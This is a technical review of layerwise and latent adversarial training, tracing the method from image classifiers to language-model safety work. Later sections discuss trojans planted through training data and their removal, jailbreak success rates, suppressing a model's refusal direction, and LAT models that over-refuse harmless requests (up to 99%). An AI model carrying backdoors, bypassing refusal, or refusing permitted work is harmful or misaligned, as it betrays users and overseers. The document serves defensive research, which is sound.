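In their abstract, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues call the robustness gains "comparable to traditional adversarial training approaches". This is fair for small perturbations. The basic layerwise network is slightly more accurate than the input-FGSM network at ε = 0.02 and almost level with it at ε = 0.04. At ε = 0.1, however, it classifies 68.37% of images correctly, compared with 77.1% for the input-FGSM network, so it makes about 38% more errors. The joint variant classifies 64.76% correctly. Both are still far more accurate than the ordinary network, which classifies 34.7% correctly.

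The paper doesn't specify whether ε applies before or after pixel normalization, so the size of these perturbations is uncertain. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, ε = 0.1 is about three times the common limit of 8/255 if it applies before normalization, but only about 6/255 if it applies after. The difference matters because robustness can fall quickly as the limit grows. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a network trained against perturbations of ε = 0.1 had 72.98% accuracy under PGD at that limit and 8.35% at ε = 0.2.

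A more serious problem is that FGSM was the only attack in these tests. Training can distort the loss near an image so that FGSM's single step fails, even though other images within the limit still fool the network. PGD is much less likely to fail this way because it updates its direction at each step. A network can therefore do well against FGSM but fail completely against PGD, as with Wong and colleagues' FGSM-trained network, which scored 0% under PGD.

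*Layer-wise Regularized Adversarial Training using Layers Sustainability Analysis (LSA) framework* (2022) also compared layer outputs for clean and perturbed images, and PGD changed them much more than FGSM in every experiment. You et al. also tested robustness with FGSM, and nobody appears to have published a PGD test of layerwise adversarial training since. The figures in the table therefore show resistance to one weak attack, and robustness to stronger attacks remains unknown.

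### Does the method keep the useful sensitivity?

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues offer an explanation, based on the Jacobian, for why their method does better on clean images and input FGSM does better on strongly perturbed ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of rates at which each output of a network changes with each input. Its singular values are the factors by which the network stretches or shrinks small changes in different directions. For example, a change of length 0.01 becomes 0.03 along a direction with a singular value of 3, and 0.001 along one with a singular value of 0.1.

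They computed these singular values for a small network with two hidden layers, trained on greyscale CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy was 39.5% with ordinary training, 40.5% with FGSM training and 43.3% with layerwise perturbations. FGSM training strongly reduced the singular values in all directions. Layerwise training strongly reduced only the smaller ones, so the network stayed responsive in the directions where it had been most sensitive. They infer that these leading directions carry the variation needed to tell classes apart, and that suppressing them improves robustness but lowers clean accuracy.

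This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't reproduce the trade-off it is meant to explain. FGSM training lowered clean accuracy in the larger network but raised it in the small one. The experiment also didn't test whether the leading directions are the useful ones. And the small network used tanh units, whose outputs stay between −1 and 1, so it couldn't weaken the perturbations by making its activations ever larger, as a ReLU network can.

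A more general argument is that training on worst-case perturbations reduces sensitivity. A small perturbation along an example's own gradient raises the loss in proportion to the gradient's size, so training on such perturbations penalizes steep gradients. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) makes this argument for hidden activations, and *UniGame* (2025) applies it to a model that handles both images and text. The argument doesn't cover perturbations along previous-batch gradients, which can lower the loss.

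### A margin across all layers

Wei and Ma give a different theoretical reason to perturb every layer. They define the all-layer margin of an image as the smallest combined perturbation to all the layers that makes the network misclassify it. If layer i computes f_i, the perturbed activations are

h_i = f_i(h_(i−1)) + δ_i · ‖h_(i−1)‖

and the margin m is the smallest possible value of √(‖δ_1‖² + … + ‖δ_k‖²) that produces a wrong label. An image that the network already gets wrong has a margin of zero. Multiplying by ‖h_(i−1)‖, the length of the previous layer's activation vector, makes each perturbation relative to the size of the activations.

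They then prove that, with high probability, every network that fits its n training images perfectly satisfies

test error ≲ (C_1 + … + C_k) / √n · √(average of 1/m²) · log² n

where C_i measures the complexity of layer i and ≲ hides a constant factor and a small extra term. In words, a network should do well on new images if its layers are simple and its training images have large margins. The complexities add up across layers, whereas some earlier bounds grew exponentially with depth. Small margins weigh heavily. If 99 images have a margin of 1 and one has a margin of 0.01, the square root is about 10 instead of 1.

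The bound describes a tendency and doesn't predict actual error rates, and larger margins don't always go with better accuracy. Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, measured margins at the input and at individual hidden layers and found that they often didn't correlate strongly with test performance. Those margins differ from the all-layer margin, but the result is a reason not to treat the bound as a full explanation.

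Wei and Ma also built a training method to enlarge the margin. For each mini-batch, it runs the network forward and backward to get every image's own gradients, takes one step of size 0.01 to find the perturbations, and then updates the weights using the perturbed loss. It multiplies each perturbation by the length of the activation vector at that layer. With a single step, the change added to an activation h works out as

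0.01 · ‖h‖² · ∇J

Multiplying the gradient by ‖h‖² prevents the network from weakening the perturbation by enlarging its activations. If h grows a hundredfold, ‖h‖² grows 10,000-fold and the gradient shrinks a hundredfold, so the perturbation also grows a hundredfold. The scaling rule of layerwise adversarial training lacks this protection.

With flip and crop augmentation, Wei and Ma's method cut WideResNet-28-10's error from 3.82% to 3.00% on CIFAR-10 and from 18.85% to 17.78% on CIFAR-100. These are the best validation errors from single runs, so small differences mean little, but Wei and Ma trained the baseline themselves and also beat tuned dropout on both datasets. The results are good evidence that perturbing hidden layers can improve a strong network's clean accuracy. They aren't evidence for using gradients from the previous batch, because this method computes fresh gradients for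 every image, which requires an extra pass.

Another experiment combined hidden-layer perturbations with PGD training on the input, then tested the networks against 50-step PGD with perturbations limited to 8/255. For WideResNet-16-10, the error on attacked CIFAR-10 images fell from 48.75% with PGD training alone to 45.94% with both. Hidden-layer perturbations can therefore add some robustness against a strong attack, at least in a network that also trains against that attack.

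## How is it related to later latent adversarial training?

Kumari, Singh and colleagues combined hidden-layer perturbations with PGD training before Wei and Ma did. Their 2019 paper, *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, called the method latent adversarial training (LAT). LAT methods perturb hidden activations, as layerwise adversarial training does, but differ in whose gradients they use, how many steps they take, which layers they perturb and what they are meant to improve.

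### Image classifiers

Kumari and colleagues started with networks already trained with PGD on the input. They then used PGD to perturb the activations at a hidden layer, attacking only the layers above it. Those layers were less robust than the whole network, which isn't very surprising, since an attack on the activations can reach states that no permitted change to the image would produce. They set ε at each layer in proportion to the average shift that adversarial images cause there. This also deals with the scaling problem, because ε grows if the network enlarges its activations.

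They then trained each network for a few more epochs on

ω · J(adversarial image) + (1 − ω) · J(adversarial activations)

with ω = 0.2 on CIFAR-10, so the hidden-layer term counted for 80%. After two epochs, accuracy under PGD was 53.84%, compared with 47.12% for a network that got more PGD training on the input alone. Clean accuracy was also slightly higher, at 87.80% against 87.27%. Random noise in the hidden layer gave no benefit (46.99%), and a single FGSM step there gave only about a quarter of it (48.83%). The clean gain didn't hold everywhere. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, clean accuracy was 89.86% with the hidden-layer term and 91.83% without it. AutoAttack came out only in 2020, so the original results rest on PGD and a few attacks that work without the model's gradients.

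Park and Lee wanted robustness without the cost of PGD. Their method, SLAT, replaces the previous-batch gradients with each image's own. It takes one signed step of 8/255 at the input and at two hidden layers, then trains on the result. On CIFAR-10 it compared with other methods as follows:

| Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM on the input | 87.42% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 100.5 |
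| SLAT | 85.91% | 47.06% | 44.62% | 104.6 |
| PGD on the input | 84.86% | 51.63% | 48.65% | 383.2 |

SLAT takes barely longer than FGSM training because FGSM's backward pass also computes the hidden gradients. Reusing gradients from the previous batch therefore saves time compared with SLAT only if the training also skips fresh input perturbations. Park and Lee attribute SLAT's robustness to its penalty on steep gradients, which keeps the loss nearly linear around each image, so a single step still approximates the worst-case perturbation well.

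SLAT lowers clean accuracy, so it isn't a regularizer in the 2018 sense. It scores roughly ten points below an ordinary Wide ResNet of the same size, which reaches about 96%. PGD training loses slightly more.

### The conflict over depth

In the 2018 paper, clean accuracy rose most when the perturbations reached the deeper layers. Park and Lee seem to have found the opposite, since accuracy under PGD fell from 47.06% to zero when they moved the hidden perturbations from the first two groups of layers to the last two. Perturbing all four groups gave 47.3% accuracy under PGD, but clean accuracy dropped to 81.41%.

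The two experiments measure different things. Park and Lee perturbed the input in every version, so their deep-layer network was an FGSM-trained network with extra perturbations near the end, and it failed in the same way as FGSM training alone. The extra perturbations evidently didn't keep the loss linear where it mattered. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues measured accuracy on clean images in a network that was overfitting, so it didn't matter whether an attacker could exploit the early layers.

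Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, offer a reason why deep layers can't provide robustness by themselves. They took ordinary networks, reset some layers and retrained only those on PGD examples. Retraining the early layers made the networks much more robust, but retraining only the late layers did not. In a ResNet-50, the activations from adversarial images already differed from clean ones after the first block, and the two sets hardly overlapped after the fourth. By then the small change in the pixels has become a large change in the activations, so training the last layers to tolerate small changes helps little.

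Kumari and colleagues' results fit this. Perturbing deeper layers made their networks more robust, up to a point near the end of the network, but the early layers had already been through PGD training.

### From pixel changes to unforeseen failures

Casper and colleagues took the technique from the 2018 paper but used it for a different purpose. They also credit blog posts written between 2019 and 2022 by the alignment researchers Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and Adam Jermyn, so the idea reached language models from more than one source.

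Their problem is that developers usually need an example of a failure in order to train it away. Take a trojan, a hidden behaviour that someone has planted through the training data and that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Developers who don't know the trigger can't realistically find it by trying inputs. But the trigger has to work by putting the network into some internal state, and a perturbation of the activations might produce a similar state without it. Casper and colleagues expect this to be easier in the hidden layers because the network represents concepts there in a more compressed and abstract form. Their objective is

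min over θ of Σ_i max over δ_i of J(g(f(x_i) + δ_i), y_i), subject to ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε

where f is the part of the network up to the chosen layer, g is the rest, and δ_i is the perturbation for example i. The inner maximization, which they approximate with PGD, finds the perturbation that does most damage. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to withstand it. Nobody expects a real attacker to have access to the activations. Many of the perturbed states could never arise from a real input, and training against this wider set is what might cover failures that nobody has thought of.

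To test this, they planted eight trojans in a ResNet-50 and then fine-tuned it on clean ImageNet images for one epoch, with adversarial perturbations to the input, adversarial perturbations to a hidden layer (LAT), or random perturbations to that layer. Across the many values of ε they tried, the networks with the best trade-offs between clean and robust accuracy all came from LAT. LAT improved the overall trade-off 68% more than input perturbations did, both for 18 kinds of attack absent from training and for trojans triggered by a patch in the image. For trojans triggered by natural features, the advantage was only 1.5%. Most of the networks trained on input perturbations became less robust to the unfamiliar attacks than they had been before fine-tuning.

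These changes are measured relative to the starting network, so a network can improve a lot and still be far from robust. The best layer was the last one before the class scores, which is odd because Goodfellow and colleagues had seen underfitting there. Perhaps one epoch of fine-tuning on an already trained network is too little to cause underfitting.

The results on text were weaker. For a classifier that detects descriptions of people being injured, LAT's advantage over perturbing the word embeddings was about 1% for both unfamiliar attacks and trojans. For the chat model Llama-2-7B, LAT removed the same trojans better than embedding perturbations on one dataset and worse on another. In some runs, training on clean text entrenched the trojan, and this happened with random, embedding and hidden-layer perturbations. Developers who don't know the trigger can't directly detect this, which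 is a serious problem for a method aimed at unknown failures.

### Steering towards a known harmful output

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the perturbation a target. Casper and colleagues' adversary makes the right answer less likely, and it doesn't matter what the model produces instead. Here each prompt x comes with a good response y, such as a refusal, and a harmful one ỹ. The adversary finds the δ within the limit that minimizes

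J(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)

which makes the harmful response as likely as possible. The training step then changes the weights to lower J(g(f(x) + δ), y), so that the model gives the good response anyway. Developers need examples of the harmful behaviour but not of the inputs that would bring it out. The perturbation covers only the prompt, and Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results from four evenly spaced layers than from one.

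They first tested resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. For Llama-3-8B, they measured the rate of harmful responses to plain requests and to five kinds of attack. The average was 19.6% for the original model, 6.0% after ordinary refusal training and 1.8% when that training also included perturbations. These perturbations were applied to the word embeddings as well as the hidden layers, so the improvement can't be credited to LAT alone. The model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. On Llama-2-7B, the same combination matched or beat R2D2, which trains on adversarial text, on all but one measure. It took 9 times as much computation as plain refusal training, while R2D2 took 6,558 times as much.

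The results on backdoors (also called trojans) are more striking. Sheshadri and colleagues took five language models with backdoors planted by other researchers and trained them to prefer harmless responses, without using the triggers. In one model, the average safety score of responses to prompts with the trigger rose from −10.1 to −4.3 after ordinary preference training, and to 2.5 after preference training with LAT. Without the trigger, the LAT model scored 4.0. They also trained models to forget hazardous knowledge, then tried to restore it by retraining on just two examples. The models recovered an average of 74.7% of the lost performance without LAT and 59.9% with it, so LAT made the forgetting only slightly more durable.

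### Independent tests and side effects

In later comparisons, LAT still makes jailbreaks much less successful, but its side effects look worse than in the original tests. In *Latent Personality Alignment*, Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) found that the LAT version of Llama 2 complied with only 13% of harmless requests, compared with 78% for the original model. LAT also lowered Llama 2's score on school mathematics problems from 24.4% to 7.7%, and Llama 3's from 75.4% to 45.8%. Le and colleagues were proposing a competing method, so they had less reason to tune LAT carefully. But Sheshadri and colleagues also say that LAT is hard to tune, and that the data, the layers and ε all matter.

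*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) compares LAT with its own defence, which adjusts activations while the model is running. LAT reached higher peak safety on three of four models. On the fourth, the two were about equally safe, but LAT harmed general performance markedly more. Users can adjust the strength of the paper's defence, while LAT fixes the trade-off between safety and general performance during training. LAT also had about twice as much training data, so the comparison isn't like-for-like.

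LAT also changes how a model represents refusal. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared Llama-2-7B's activations on harmful and harmless requests. The two main directions of variation accounted for 54% of the variance in the differences in the original model, and about 74% after LAT. Refusal had become more concentrated, although Abbas and colleagues had expected LAT to spread it out so that suppressing one direction would do less damage.

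They then suppressed each model's own main refusal direction. The LAT model still refused 16.9% of harmful requests, compared with 20.4% for the original and 38.1% for a model trained with embedding perturbations. The confidence intervals for the first two overlap, so LAT may not have made the model any weaker than the original, but the LAT model clearly did worse than the one trained with embedding perturbations. Suppressing the LAT model's refusal direction was also the most damaging in all three models.

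### Cheaper and broader versions

The cost of finding perturbations, which led Sankaranarayanan and colleagues to reuse old gradients, is still a concern. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, estimate that eight PGD steps take up about two-thirds of LAT's computation. They freeze the model and train only a small correction to its activations, confined to a few directions (hence "low-rank"). They also compute the perturbations on a copy of the model with a quarter of the neurons removed from certain layers. For a film-review classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B, they measured:

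| Training | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Trillion operations per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98% | 97% | – |
| R2D2 | 100% | 58% | 3,750 |
| Embedding perturbations | 98% | 8% | 185 |
| LAT | 95% | 2% | 167 |
| Low-rank defence | 98% | 15% | 140 |

LAT was the most robust and had the lowest clean accuracy. The low-rank defence is somewhat less robust and saves a modest amount of computation, although it trains only 0.0066% as many values as the model contains.

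The pruned copy resembles the 2018 shortcut in that both replace the true gradient with one that takes less compute. He and colleagues measured how good the substitute has to be. With a smaller model, the attack success rate was 26% when they used the full model to find perturbations, 33% when they removed the least important quarter of the neurons, 89% when they removed the least important half, and 95% when they removed a random quarter. All of these gradients came from the right example. A gradient from a different example could easily be a worse substitute, though nobody seems to have tried one in a language model.

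Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, reduce the amount of data that latent adversarial training (LAT) needs. They build on Le and colleagues' work, which uses statements from personality questionnaires in place of harmful requests. The model learns to disagree with 66 statements such as "I insult people" while a perturbation pushes it to agree. On Qwen3-8B, this brought the success rates of direct requests and five jailbreak methods close to zero within minutes of training. Standard LAT used 4,947 harmful prompts, plus 165,297 harmless ones to preserve general ability. Merzouk and colleagues stopped standard LAT as soon as general performance began to fall, which left the model more vulnerable than in the original LAT work. Even so, on Llama-3-8B, standard LAT was slightly better against some attacks.

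Some of this resistance may be over-refusal. The original Qwen model refused 53% of harmless prompts that look harmful, the personality-trained model 66% and the LAT model 99%. In Le and colleagues' earlier version, however, the two methods refused such prompts at nearly the same rate, 97.3% for the personality method and 99.6% for LAT.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, object that steering towards a fixed harmful response exposes the model to only one kind of failure at a time. They learn several perturbations v_1, …, v_K together at an early layer. Each v_k causes an average shift c_k at a deeper layer across a batch of harmful prompts, and the perturbations are chosen to maximize the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix [c_1, …, c_K]. This favours shifts that are large and different from one another. Two shifts of length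 3 have a nuclear norm of about 4.2 if they point in the same direction and 6 if they are at right angles. The model then learns to refuse harmful prompts under every v_k and to keep its original behaviour on harmless ones. Chen and colleagues report more varied harmful outputs during training and better resistance to jailbreaks afterwards.

### What carried over from 2018

Names are a poor guide to how closely these methods are related. "Layer-wise Adversarial Patch Training", from *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025), sounds like a direct descendant of the 2018 method, but it adds random perturbations to chosen layers and uses no gradients to choose them. The adversarial methods compare as follows:

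| Method | Gradient | Steps | Where | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sankaranarayanan and colleagues | Another image's, from the previous mini-batch | No extra ones | Every convolutional block | Clean accuracy |
| Kumari and colleagues | Each image's own | Several | Input and one hidden layer | Robust accuracy |
| Park and Lee | Each image's own | One | Input and two hidden layers | Robust accuracy at low cost |
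| Casper and colleagues | Each example's own | Several | One hidden layer | Resistance to unforeseen failures |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Each prompt's own, towards a harmful response | Several | Usually four hidden layers | Removal of known harmful behaviour |
| He and colleagues | Each text's own, from a pruned copy | Eight | One hidden layer | Lower cost |
| Merzouk and colleagues | Each statement's own, towards the wrong answer | 16 | Embeddings and four hidden layers | Jailbreak resistance without harmful data |
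| Chen and colleagues | Shared across a batch of harmful prompts | Several | One early layer | Resistance to varied failures |

Later methods also perturb hidden activations in the hope of preserving clean accuracy, but they no longer use the gradient from the previous batch. Reusing it would make little sense in targeted LAT, where the perturbation has to push a particular prompt towards a particular response, because a gradient saved from another prompt would push towards a different response. Words in two prompts also don't line up the way pixels in two images do. Chen and colleagues come closest to the old assumption that a harmful direction carries over from one example to another, but they search for directions that carry over.

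Later latent adversarial training methods also no longer perturb every layer. Perturbing one to four hidden layers has been enough, and Park and Lee found that perturbing more layers lowered accuracy on clean inputs.

Later latent adversarial training (LAT) differs most in its aim. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues wanted to beat ordinary training on ordinary data. Researchers who use LAT on language models mostly check how little general ability the model loses, so their results provide almost no evidence about whether perturbing hidden layers works as a regularizer.
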